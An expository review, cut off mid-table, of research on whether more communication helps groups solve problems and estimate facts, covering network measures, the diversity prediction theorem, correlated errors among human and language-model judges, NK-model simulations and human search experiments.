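# Does more communication make groups smarter? Evidence from people and AI agents

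## What communication bandwidth is and how a group's performance is measured

Communication bandwidth is how much information the members of a group can pass to one another. It depends on how many members can reach each other, how often they communicate and how much each exchange carries. Sociologists, psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists have studied whether groups with more bandwidth solve problems better and judge facts more accurately. They have used computer simulations, experiments with volunteers and, more recently, groups of AI agents that read each other's messages.

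There are good reasons to think more communication could either help or hurt a group. When members exchange a lot, good ideas spread quickly, someone notices the mistakes, and fewer people repeat work others have done. But people who hear of a good idea early tend to adopt it and drop what they were working on, so if the idea is only second best, nobody may be left looking for the best one. Communication can also make a group's judgements of fact less accurate. Separate guesses miss in different directions, so their errors partly cancel when averaged, but people who have listened to each other may all miss in the same direction.

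Research supports both expectations. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents that copied more successful agents while working on a complex problem. When information travelled faster, the group did better at first but worse in the long run. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people solved a complex problem of the kind thought to favour slow communication. The groups in which information travelled fast did better. Conflicts like this are hard to judge without knowing what each study varied, what task it set and how it measured success.

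### What "more communication" can mean

Suppose ten researchers work on the same problem and hold weekly calls in pairs. Their bandwidth rises if each of them calls more colleagues, which adds links, or if the calls become daily. It also rises if they spend an hour on each call discussing the results behind plan B instead of just saying "plan B looks promising". These changes may have different effects, and in practice one may come at the expense of another.

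Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, argue that this happens routinely. They use "channel bandwidth" more narrowly, for the volume, frequency and richness of communication on a single tie. They prefer the term to "strong tie" because closeness and volume can differ. For example, a person may love a parent more than a coworker but exchange far more with the coworker. They argue that the contacts most likely to know something new move in other circles, and that people talk to such contacts seldom and briefly. A wide-ranging set of contacts therefore offers more novelty per message but fewer messages, with less in each. A study that counts only links will miss this difference in how much each link carries.

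The kind of information sent over a link also matters. A member can share only a conclusion ("the answer is about 40"), a working solution that others can copy, or evidence that lets them draw their own conclusions. Someone who receives only a conclusion can adopt it, ignore it or move their own answer partway towards it. Sharing evidence lets the recipient combine it with other evidence and reach an answer that neither person had before.

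*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) examined the search for facts and the search for answers separately in one experiment. Groups of 16 people had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, and on what target, where and when. Members searched a database for clues, sent clues to their neighbours in the network and could look up the answers their neighbours had entered. The experimenters varied clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. In a network of four tight clusters of four people, members duplicated less of each other's searching than in the two least clustered networks, because they knew which facts their neighbours already held, but they also came up with fewer different theories. A result about sharing answers may therefore not hold for sharing evidence.

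### Describing who can reach whom

A network consists of the members of a group, called nodes, and the links along which they can see or tell each other things. The simplest case is a line of five people, each of whom sees only the person on either side:

A – B – C – D – E

When five people, A to E, are linked in a line, four of the ten possible pairs have a link. Density is the share of all possible links that exist, here 0.4. Average path length is the mean number of steps between two members along the shortest route. A is one step from B and four from E, and the mean over all ten pairs is 2. If everyone can see everyone, all ten links exist, and density and average path length are both 1. News that starts with A needs four rounds of telling to reach E in the line and one in the full group. Average path length grows with the size of the line, reaching about 34 for 100 people, but stays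 at 1 in a full group.

Researchers call a network efficient when its average path length is short. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) defines efficiency as roughly the inverse of that length. The term describes only how few steps information needs to travel between members, so an efficient network can still produce poor results.

Adding links to a network shortens its paths, but so can rearranging the links it has. Shore and colleagues used a network of four clusters with only a few links between them, and made a second network by replacing some of its links with shortcuts between distant members. The average number of links per person was almost the same, at 3.5 and 3.6. Each person had 15 others to link to, so the density of both networks was just under a quarter. Yet the average path length fell from about 2.5 to about 2, and the clustering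 coefficient, which is 1 when all of a person's contacts know each other, fell from 0.67 to 0.30. The shortcuts also raised centralization, the degree to which influence is concentrated in a few members. If two such groups perform differently, density can't explain it, but path length, clustering or centralization could.

### Searching for a solution and estimating a fact

Most experiments on bandwidth use one of two kinds of task. In a search task, the group looks for a good solution, such as a design or a route, and members can usually see how well each attempt scores. A member who sees that a neighbour's solution scored higher has good reason to copy it. In an estimation task, the group tries to guess a true value, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Nobody learns how close a guess is until the end, so a member who sees a neighbour's guess cannot tell whether it is better than their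 own.

Hemmatian and colleagues divide group tasks more finely, into competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion and collective decision-making, each with its own criterion for success. In coordination, for example, members succeed by making matching or complementary choices. The researchers warn that a claim well established for one of these tasks may be untested for another.

The tension in search tasks is usually called exploration versus exploitation, a contrast that the organization theorist James March drew in 1991. Exploration covers search, experiment and discovery, with returns that March called "uncertain, distant, and often negative". Exploitation covers refinement, selection and implementation of what is already known, with returns that are "positive, proximate, and predictable". Network researchers have since narrowed both terms to events they can count. Exploration means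 producing a solution that the group did not have, and exploitation means adopting one that it did. Shore and colleagues, for instance, counted the distinct theories that a group entered. They recorded a copy when someone looked at a neighbour's answers and their next entry, made within ten minutes, was one of those answers.

How much exploration a group needs depends on the problem. If every small improvement leads toward the same best solution, copying the leader saves time and does no harm. A rugged problem has many solutions that no small change can improve, even though better ones exist elsewhere, so a group that copies too early can get stuck.

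Success also has more than one meaning. Farmers who each plant their own field need the average farmer to have a good method. A firm that can test ten prototypes but will build only one needs the best prototype to be good. A bank that averages its forecasters' predictions needs the combined prediction to be accurate. Communication can improve one of these measures while worsening another. In a search task, it can raise the average member's result, because weak members copy strong ones, but lower the best result the group ever reaches. The comparison between groups also depends on when performance is measured, since Lazer and Friedman's fast networks led early and trailed later.

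Whether a group appears to outperform its members can depend on whether it is compared with the average member or the best one, even when the members don't communicate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. On one set of 1,000 items, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 67.5% for the average model and 71.8% for the best. On a different set, the vote scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. Kohli points out that earlier work in favour of such panels compared them with the average judge, so the findings do not contradict each other. Comparing a group with its best member is a demanding test because the group often doesn't know who that is until someone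 has marked the answers.

### Diversity and collective error

For estimation tasks an exact equation ties together the average member, the combined answer and the spread of the guesses. Collective error is the distance between the truth and the group's combined answer, here the mean. Diversity is how much the guesses differ from one another, here their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* gives the relation under its usual name, the diversity prediction theorem:

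squared collective error = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses

The proof starts from the fact that a member's error is the difference between the guess and the group's mean plus the difference between that mean and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over all members, the cross term disappears because the differences from the mean add up to zero. The average squared individual error therefore equals the variance plus the squared collective error, and rearranging gives the equation above.

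Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150 before they talk. The table shows what happens in two possible discussions, a balanced one and one in which the person who guessed 150 persuades the others to move up.

| | Guesses | Mean | Squared collective error | Average squared individual error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 70, 90, 110, 150 | 105 | 25 | 900 | 875 |
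| After a balanced discussion | 100, 104, 106, 110 | 105 | 25 | 38 | 13 |
| After the highest guesser prevails | 118, 120, 122, 124 | 121 | 441 | 446 | 5 |

The balanced discussion helps every member. The average squared error falls from 900 to 38, and one person now has the exact answer. Diversity also falls, from 875 to 13. But the group's mean has not moved, so its combined answer is just as accurate as before. In the other discussion, the members are again close to agreement and their average squared error has halved, but the group's mean is now off by 21 instead of 5. Homogeneity is therefore different from error, because a group can come to agree without its combined answer getting worse, and it can also agree on a bad answer.

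*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) writes the equation in terms of change, so that the change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. For the balanced discussion, this gives −862 = 0 − 862, so the members' entire improvement came from moving closer together. Mahjabin and Baten (2025) conclude in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* that interaction helps the combined answer only if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of diversity. In their simulations, calibrated with people's answers from four earlier studies, agents that weighed evidence better and resisted partisan bias ended up with smaller individual errors and less diversity. The combined answer improved because diversity fell by less than individual error.

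*The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* explains why the equation does not show that groups should be made more diverse. The equation holds for any set of guesses, so it cannot predict what happens when diversity rises. A new member with a wild guess adds both variance and individual error, so the combined answer may become more or less accurate. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) adds that the theorem guarantees only that the squared collective error never exceeds the average squared individual error. This guarantee is weak because the mean can still be less accurate than most of the guesses. For example, if three people guess 100 and one guesses 200 when the truth is 100, the mean is 125, even though three of the four guesses are exactly right.

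The equation also shows a problem with how some studies report their results. They define the wisdom of a crowd as its advantage over its average member. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* compares two crowds of three people estimating a quantity whose true value is 0. The first crowd guesses 12, −14 and 3, and the second guesses 0, −2 and 1. Both have a squared collective error of 0.11, but the average squared individual error is 116.33 in the first and 1.67 in the second. By that definition the first crowd is far wiser, although its combined answer is no better and its members are much less accurate. The advantage equals the variance of the guesses, so any discussion that brings people closer together will shrink it, whether or not the discussion does any harm.

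Whether discussion appears to help a group can also depend on how the guesses are combined. The equation applies to the mean, which the balanced discussion did not change. The median of the four original guesses above was exactly right at 100, but it rose to 105 after that discussion, even though every member's guess became more accurate.

Experimenters can measure a group's diversity and its collective error separately. Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) did this with 141 people in 23 groups in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*. Participants marked places on a map of London, sometimes saw a star at the group's average position, and then answered again. When people were rewarded for their own accuracy, those who saw the star moved toward it, diversity fell and the group's error grew. When the reward depended on the group's answer, the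 star changed neither diversity nor error. The bandwidth was a single point on a map in both conditions, but people used it differently. Because the study had only 23 groups and one kind of question, it is better evidence that incentives can matter than of how much they matter.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of opinions

The equation above describes a single question. It takes many questions to see whether members tend to be wrong together. If two forecasters overestimate on the same questions, their errors are correlated, and averaging their forecasts cancels less of the error.

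Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two members, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Suppose also that all n members are equally accurate, with error variance s², and that their errors average out to zero in the long run. The variance of the group's mean is then (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). With m fully independent members it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions to which the group is equivalent:

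effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this formula for experts whose opinions are correlated. The expression is older, and Kohli credits it to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. By this formula, a hundred people whose errors correlate at only 0.1 count as about 9 independent people.

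| Correlation r | 10 members | 100 members | 1,000 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The ceiling is 1/r, however many members join. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit and a related result for majority votes. As a group with a shared source of error grows, the chance that the majority is wrong levels off above zero, at the probability that the shared source makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Extra voters cannot help on questions where the shared source has this effect.

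Group members' errors can correlate even if the members never talk. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, trace much of the agreement between experts to shared data, similar training and overlapping methods. They cite thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of the magazine's page sales had an average correlation of 0.60, and sports forecasters with correlations of 0.84 and above. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so these figures can't be used directly in the formula, which needs correlations between errors.

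Kohli measured errors in nine language models that never exchanged a message. Their mistakes on the first set of items had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap on other material, with 16 language-model judges worth about 4.7 independent ones. The estimate also depends on the method: for a panel of ten judges, the same study obtained 3.5 from the formula and 6.7 from a measure that uses the whole pattern of correlations.

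Communication can also make errors correlated. If 100 people with independent errors consult each other until their errors correlate at 0.1, then by the formula they count as only 9 independent people. Each member's typical error would have to fall by about 70% for the group's average to stay as accurate as before.

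## Simulated problem solvers who copy their best neighbour

In a search task, copying the member with the best solution can backfire. Suppose a team faces three yes/no choices, and each plan is written as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The plan 000 scores 5, any plan with a single 1 scores 3, any plan with two 1s scores 4, and 111 scores 10. Each person changes one digit at a time and keeps the change only if it raises the score.

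Someone at 110 earns 4. Changing either 1 would lower that to 3, but changing the 0 leads to 111, so a person left alone will soon earn 10. If this person first sees a colleague at 000, who earns 5, and copies them, they immediately earn 1 more. But now both are stuck, because every single change from 000 lowers earnings to 3. Researchers call a plan like 000 a local optimum.

Two people who copy each other can do worse than one person working alone. Someone who starts from a random plan and works alone finds 111 in 75% of cases. If two people work separately, at least one of them finds it in 94% of cases. If they check on each other before every step and copy whoever is ahead, this falls to 72%, because once one of them is at 000 and neither is at 111, both end up at 000.

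### March's slow learners

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, studied an early version of this problem, in which people copy their organization's official beliefs instead of a successful colleague. The model represents reality as 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Each of the organization's 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organization also has a "code" of official beliefs, which are all 0 at the start.

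In each period, each member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability, which March calls the socialization rate. The code moves towards the majority view among the members who are right about more facts than it is. Members never observe reality or learn directly from each other, so their beliefs can improve only through the code.

Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, right or wrong, and learning stops. March ran 80 simulations of each setting and found that when members learned quickly from the code, the organization reached this point sooner but got fewer facts right. Each member gains by learning quickly, since the code is more accurate than the average member's beliefs. But the code can improve only through members who disagree with it, and fast learners soon stop disagreeing. The final beliefs were by far the most accurate when members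 learned slowly from the code and the code changed quickly in response to them.

March also mixed slow learners, who adopted the code's beliefs with probability 0.1, with fast learners, who did so with probability 0.9. The mixed organizations ended up with more knowledge than organizations whose members all learned at the same average rate. Before they reached that level, the fast learners got most of the benefit from improvements that came mainly from the slow learners, so March saw no obvious reason for anyone to volunteer as a slow learner.

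New recruits could also supply disagreement. Although they knew less than the people they replaced, moderate turnover made the code more accurate when socialization was fast. Turnover mattered even more when the facts could change. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping per period and there was no turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody could correct an outdated belief. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

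Everyone in March's model communicates through a single code, so bandwidth can vary only in how readily people adopt what they hear. In Lazer and Friedman's 2007 simulation, agents could work on a problem both by copying each other through a network and by exploring on their own.

### Rugged problems and the NK model

Their problem came from the NK model, which biologists developed to study how genes jointly affect an organism's fitness. A solution is a string of N digits, each 0 or 1. Each digit contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on its own value and on the values of K other digits. The payoff is the average contribution:

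payoff = (1/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

Here c₁ is the first digit's contribution, which depends on that digit's value and the values of K other digits. The other digits' contributions are defined the same way.

K sets how rugged the problem is. When K = 0, each digit has a best value regardless of the others, so anyone who tests one digit at a time will reach the best solution. When K = 5, changing a digit alters its own contribution and, on average, those of five others, so a change that helps in one solution may hurt in another. When K is at its maximum, N − 1, any change redraws every contribution, so the payoff of a solution doesn't help predict the payoffs of similar ones. With 20 digits, a solution then has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 solutions that differ from it by one digit, so about 50,000 of the 1,048,576 possible solutions are local optima.

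Lazer and Friedman chose N = 20 and K = 5. At this setting, similar solutions tend to have similar payoffs, so it makes sense to search near a good one, but there are many local optima where a search can get stuck. They also divided each payoff by the highest available and raised the result to the eighth power, which widened the differences near the top. A solution worth 90% of the maximum scored only 0.43, and one worth 80% scored 0.17.

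### A line against a fully connected network

Each simulation started with 100 agents at random solutions. In every round, an agent looked at its network neighbours' solutions and payoffs. If the best neighbour was doing better, the agent copied that neighbour's whole solution and tested nothing new that round. Otherwise it changed one randomly chosen digit of its own solution and kept the change if the payoff rose. Lazer and Friedman generated 1,000 problems and measured performance as the average payoff of all the agents.

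In a fully connected network, every agent saw the best starting solution at once. After the first round, the 100 starting solutions had shrunk to one or two: the leader's solution and, if the leader's own test had succeeded, an improved version of it. With 100 agents each testing one of 20 digits, the group tried almost every possible change in a single round, so it improved very fast. But because all the agents were searching from nearly the same solution, none was exploring elsewhere when the group reached a local optimum.

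In a line of 100 agents, a good solution takes 99 rounds to travel from one end to the other. At step 16, the agents in the line still held about 13 different solutions. While a fairly good solution spreads from one part of the line, agents elsewhere keep improving their own, and some reach a higher payoff before it arrives. The better solution then spreads instead. The fully connected network improved quickly and then levelled off, while the line improved more slowly but ended with a higher payoff.

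### Frequency, copying errors and density

Lazer and Friedman found the same trade-off when they kept the network fixed and varied how often agents looked at their neighbours, which they called "velocity". Less frequent contact slowed the early gains but gave better results in the long run. Copying errors had a similar effect, because an agent that miscopies a digit ends up with a solution close to its best neighbour's but not identical, which adds some variety.

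*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) describes a later NK model with much higher error rates. When an agent copied a solution, it had a set chance of failing to copy each digit, in which case it kept its own. Solutions improved as the error rate rose, up to the highest rate tested, 50%. At that rate, a copy is a mixture of two solutions, so part of the benefit may come from combining them.

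Lazer and Friedman found that performance in networks with randomly placed links followed an inverted U, rising and then falling as they added links. A random network with very few links is usually split into separate pieces, and an agent in one piece can never learn of a better solution found in another, so extra links help by joining the pieces. Among networks that were already in one piece, additional links only lowered long-run performance. The inverted U therefore shows that members need some path to each other, which a line provides with the fewest possible links.

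### How hard the problem has to be

When Lazer and Friedman set K to 0, slow networks lost their long-run advantage. The problem then had only one peak, every connected group reached it, and the fully connected group got there first.

In *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014) reran the model for every K from 0 to 19, again comparing a line with a fully connected network. They also changed the measure of success from the agents' average performance to how often at least one of the 100 agents found the best possible solution. For each K, they ran the model 100 times on each of 100 problems.

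The line did better in the long run at intermediate values of K, but its advantage shrank towards zero at the lowest and highest values. On easy problems, both groups found the best solution. On the hardest problems, knowing a good solution doesn't help in finding a better one, so having neighbours made little difference. Herrmann and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task, planning the shortest route through up to 20 cities, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to the NK model.

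This extends Lazer and Friedman's result by showing that slow networks can improve the best solution as well as the average one, but it also narrows the result to a middle range of difficulty. It is hard to say in advance where a real problem falls in that range, since K has no obvious equivalent outside the model.

### Whom agents copy

All these results depend on agents copying their most successful neighbour. This rule is still common in simulations. For example, *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses it for scientists choosing research strategies, although each scientist consults others only with a certain probability.

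Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, compared two rules for copying neighbours. Their 100 agents each looked at a random sample of three or nine of their contacts. Under the "best member" rule, an agent considered the solution with the highest payoff in the sample. Under the "conformity" rule, it considered the most common solution, or searched alone if no solution was more common than the others. Under both rules, the agent switched only if the solution it considered had a higher payoff than its own. Otherwise, it tested a change to one digit of its own solution.

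Barkoczi and Galesic ran these agents for 200 steps in ten networks, on problems with N = 15 and K = 0 or 7. In nine networks every agent had 19 contacts, and in the tenth everyone was linked to everyone. The researchers measured how slowly each network spread information by its diameter, the number of links between the two members furthest apart. On the rugged problem, with samples of three, agents that copied the best member tended to do better in slow networks, while agents that copied the most common solution tended to do better in fast ones. The correlation between diameter and average payoff was 0.83 under the best-member rule and −0.77 under conformity. These correlations are rough because they come from only ten networks, some with the same diameter.

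Conformity worked well because it delayed copying. At the start, almost every agent has a different solution, so a sample of three seldom contains two matching solutions, and most agents search on their own. A solution starts to spread only when several agents hold it, which gives other agents time to find something better. When copying is this slow, short paths do little harm and help good solutions spread. Conformity with samples of three also beat the best-member rule in all ten networks. On the simple problem, where delay had no benefit, copying the best member was fastest.

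Barkoczi and Galesic suggest that this could explain why Mason and Watts's volunteers did better in fast networks, since the volunteers were especially likely to copy solutions that several neighbours shared. This is plausible, but nobody recorded which rule the volunteers followed.

Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, made a smaller change to Lazer and Friedman's rule. Agents copied a neighbour chosen at random from those doing better than they were, rather than the best one. These groups improved more slowly at first but usually ended higher. As Wu made the network denser, long-run performance fell sharply in groups that copied the best neighbour but stayed high in the others. This matters in practice because it may be easier to change how people learn from colleagues than to stop them from talking.

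Wu's rule was less reliable when agents copied in every round. Suppose agents hold solutions worth 1, 2 and 3, with a peak worth 4 near the second and a peak worth 5 near the third. Agents that copy the best solution all move to the third and then find the 5. Agents that follow Wu's rule and copy any better solution split between the second and third, and if someone finds the 4 first, it may spread before anyone finds the 5. When copying was less frequent, agents had time to find both peaks before comparing results, and Wu's rule did better at every setting tested.

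In a mixed group, agents that copied the best did better early on than those that followed Wu's rule of copying anyone better, though both types ended at the same solution. The agents that copied the best benefited from the others' wider search, just as March's fast learners benefited from the slow ones. The mixed group's final result was better than that of a group that only copied the best, but worse than that of a group that only followed Wu's rule. A rule that is good for the group can therefore be hard to sustain if members choose their own rules.

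Smaldino and colleagues argue that sparse links, infrequent contact, copying errors and conformity all help because they preserve different solutions for longer before the group agrees on one. They call this "transient diversity", because the group must eventually converge to benefit from what it has found. On this account, these factors are partly substitutes, so a group that already has one may gain nothing from another. In several models, fast networks do perform better once something else maintains the diversity of solutions.

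The review covers several families of models, but in all of them agents can tell exactly how good each solution is, agree about it, and share the same goal. Because the models share these assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence about real teams than their number suggests. People who can't tell which of two plans is better may have trouble settling on one at all.

Agents can also borrow part of a solution. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) simulated 100 firms, each facing 48 linked yes/no decisions. A firm could learn from others only when no single change of its own would help. Even so, when firms copied the best competitor they could see, the industry's diversity fell by 0.140 on the study's scale over the second stage of the simulation. It fell by only 0.060 when firms instead chose the partial practice that best fitted their own situation from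 a shared catalogue, drawn from patterns common to several leading firms. The two arrangements differ both in where the practices come from and in whether firms check the fit, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more.

### Contributing skills as well as copying

In the models so far, a neighbour helps only by having a better solution to copy. Colleagues can also help someone who is ahead of them by pointing out a possibility that person has missed. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) model both kinds of help in *Copy or collaborate?*.

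Sixteen agents search a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each cell is a possible solution, its height is the payoff, and the landscape has many peaks. Every cell and every agent has one of 100 skills, assigned at random. An agent can see the payoffs of the eight cells around it and of any cell within six units that matches its own skill. On its turn, it either copies, by also considering the cells its network neighbours occupy, or collaborates, by also considering cells near its own that match those neighbours' skills. It then moves to the best cell it knows of, if that is better than its own.

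About 100 cells lie within six units of an agent but not next to it, so each additional skill reveals about one more cell on average. By collaborating, an agent gains about two more options in the middle of a line, where it has two neighbours, and about 14 in a fully connected group. More links therefore give an agent more ways to leave a local optimum if it collaborates, but more chances to abandon its own search if it copies.

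Akçakır and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared the groups with 16 agents that worked alone and shared nothing. On the rugged landscape, the best solution found by fully connected groups that only copied was worse than the best one found by the isolated agents. Copying raised the average payoff, however, because everyone ended up with the best solution the group had found. A team of such agents that needs only one good design would do better not to communicate until the end, but copying is worthwhile if every member has to use the solution.

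The best solutions found by groups that mostly collaborated were better than the best found by isolated agents. So these groups, unlike the copying groups, could reach solutions that none of their members would have found alone. But when agents only collaborated, the weaker ones never caught up. The average payoff fell, the worst member did worse, and payoffs became more unequal. In the long run, a small amount of copying closed most of the gap in average payoff.

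Which network performed better depended on how agents communicated. When agents only copied, the line beat the fully connected network, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. When they only collaborated, the fully connected network had both a higher best payoff and a higher average payoff. Akçakır and colleagues also started from a line and added random links until every agent was linked to every other. As they added links, average performance fell among agents that copied and rose among those that collaborated. Since a line already connects all agents, at least indirectly, the decline under copying fits Lazer and Friedman's finding about connected networks.

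These results depend on neighbours having different skills. In the model, skills are assigned at random, so every skill is equally useful and a new neighbour usually brings a new one. Real colleagues often have overlapping training, which would make additional links less valuable. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan, 2024) reports that, in a separate model, a mix of skills helped on complex tasks only in dense networks. In sparse networks, groups with uniform skills did better on these tasks, and on simple tasks a mix of skills always hurt.

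The main version of Akçakır and colleagues' model also leaves out the time that collaboration takes, such as the time needed to ask 15 people for advice. When they limited how many neighbours an agent could consult per step, dense networks and frequent collaboration became less valuable. Sparser networks were still better for copying, and denser ones for collaboration.

Because collaboration improves the best solution and copying spreads it, Akçakır and colleagues also tried combining them in sequence, a rule they call "collaborate first, copy later". Groups collaborated for the first few of ten rounds, then only copied. With at least one round of collaboration, the fully connected network beat the line network on both the best and the average payoff. Early on, its many links gave each agent more skills to draw on. Later, when the agents had little left to explore, the same links spread the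 best solution quickly and with little loss.

When a group has to switch to copying depends on its network. In a fully connected group, one round of copying brings everyone up to the best solution, so the group can keep collaborating until the second-to-last round. In a line of 16, a solution found at one end needs up to 15 rounds to reach the other, more than the simulation allows. Lines that switched late therefore ran out of time, and their average payoff dropped even when one member had found a very good solution.

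## Experiments on people searching for the best solution

Simulated agents copy by a fixed rule, but people decide when to copy and what to try next. Several research teams have therefore placed volunteers in artificial networks and recorded how they search. Two of these experiments led to opposite conclusions about fast networks, although both ran for 15 rounds and used problems with several local optima.

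### Groups of 16 on a hidden map

In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts asked groups of 16 people to search a map in an online game called Wildcat Wells. In each round, every player chose a point on the map and earned the payoff hidden there. The payoffs formed one highest peak and several lower ones, and nearby points tended to pay similar amounts. After each round, players saw where their three neighbours in the network had searched and how much each had earned. Because everyone chose at the same time, information took one round to cross each link.

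Mason and Watts compared eight networks, each with 24 links and three neighbours per player, so density was always 0.2. Only the arrangement of the links differed, which made the average path length range from 2.20 to 3.87. This design avoids a weakness in Lazer and Friedman's comparison of a line with a fully connected network. Agents in a fully connected network both hear news sooner and see far more solutions in each round.

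Groups that shared information did better on average than people who searched independently, because good solutions could spread. Groups in efficient networks also did better than groups in inefficient ones, contrary to what Lazer and Friedman's model had predicted for this kind of problem.

Mason and Watts explain the result by how individual players chose between exploring and exploiting. These choices depended on the network, on how many more points one peak gave than another, and on strategic considerations. For example, a player who explores gives up points, but everyone who hears the result benefits. In a workshop abstract on networked search, Mason (2011) described this conflict between each player's gain from exploiting solutions others had found and the group's gain from exploration.

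People also copied differently from Lazer and Friedman's agents, which copied a neighbour's entire solution. Mason and Watts found that human copying was partial and noisy, according to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026). A player who aims near a neighbour's best point, but not exactly at it, also tests a new point. On this account, imprecise copying preserved some variety, as copying errors did in the simulations, so the groups gained speed without the usual drawback.

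Shore and colleagues add that the efficient groups in this experiment explored more than the inefficient ones. This result is consistent with the general idea that groups do better in the long run if they explore more, but not with the prediction that slow networks would explore more.

He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of the human games as a point of comparison for a study of AI agents. The games came from 29 sessions, each with one game on every network. Players earned 4.65 fewer points per round for each additional step of average path length, or about 7.8 points fewer on the network with the longest paths than on the one with the shortest.

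The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one observation. If each game counts separately, a slope at least this steep would turn up about 1% of the time even if path length had no effect (p = 0.010). But there were only eight networks, and each may have peculiarities unrelated to path length. When He and colleagues averaged the games on each network and analysed the eight averages, the slope stayed the same but p rose to 0.082. The 95% interval for this analysis runs from a loss of about 10 points per step to a gain of about 1. The games are therefore fairly good evidence that groups on the shorter-path networks in this set earned more, but weaker evidence that short paths help in general.

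The same data show roughly how people copied. From the second round on, 54% of choices landed within three cells of a point that a neighbour had chosen in the previous round, compared with less than 1% if players had chosen at random. The 54% figure overstates deliberate copying because it includes players who stayed where they were while a neighbour was close by. Players who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69). The average distance between two players fell from 43 cells in the first round to 10 in the last, on a map about 100 cells wide. The groups converged, but not onto a single point, which fits the idea that imprecise copying preserved some variety.

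### Data scientists in paired competitions

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, stayed much closer to Lazer and Friedman's model. They asked 180 people with training in statistics to choose which variables to include in a predictive model, for example one that forecasts a large company's weekly sales. Most problems offered 14 variables, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible models. Brackbill and Centola altered the data so that some variables helped only when a particular other variable was also in the model, which gave each problem between 9 and 16 local optima.

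Each of the eight trials compared two groups that had the same problem and the same set of starting models. In one group, everyone was linked to everyone else. In the other, members formed a ring, and each was linked to the two nearest people on either side. Seven trials used groups of 10 and one used groups of 20. In each one-minute round, a participant could add or remove one variable, or adopt the whole model of a neighbour who was doing better. Participants received up to $10, depending on how good their final model was.

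After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the rings, because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best model available. But in every trial, the ring ended with a better average model and a better top model than the fully connected group. The rings' top models were 20% better on average. Four rings found the best possible model, and no fully connected group did. By the end, 84% of the people in rings had a model that beat the best one in the matching fully connected group.

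Although people in the rings had fewer neighbours to copy, Brackbill and Centola found no difference in how often the two kinds of group chose to explore (p = 0.95). With only eight pairs of groups, the test could have missed a small difference, but that would hardly explain why the rings found 36% more distinct models. The rings found more because their members explored from more varied starting models. A model built from 14 candidate variables can change in only 14 ways if a person adds or removes one variable at a time. Ten people who hold the same model therefore have 14 changes to test between them, while ten people with ten different models have up to 140.

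In a ring of 10, the delay was short because a good model could reach everyone within three rounds. In one trial that Brackbill and Centola describe in detail, most members of the ring had passed the fully connected group's best model by round 5, and a majority were close to the best possible solution by round 10.

The rings probably didn't win all eight trials by luck. If both networks were equally good, one of them would win all eight less than 1% of the time. But according to their supporting material, Brackbill and Centola built the eight trials from only three data sets. Five trials used the same sales data, including all four in which a ring found the best possible model. The researchers shuffled the variables each time so participants couldn't recognize the pattern, but the underlying problem was the same. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about these problems, but weaker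 evidence about complex problems in general.

### Why the results conflict

The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect which network does better.

| | Mason and Watts | Brackbill and Centola |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Eight arrangements, three neighbours each | Everyone linked, or a ring with four neighbours each |
| Density | 0.2 in all eight | 1 against 0.44 (0.21 in the ring of 20) |
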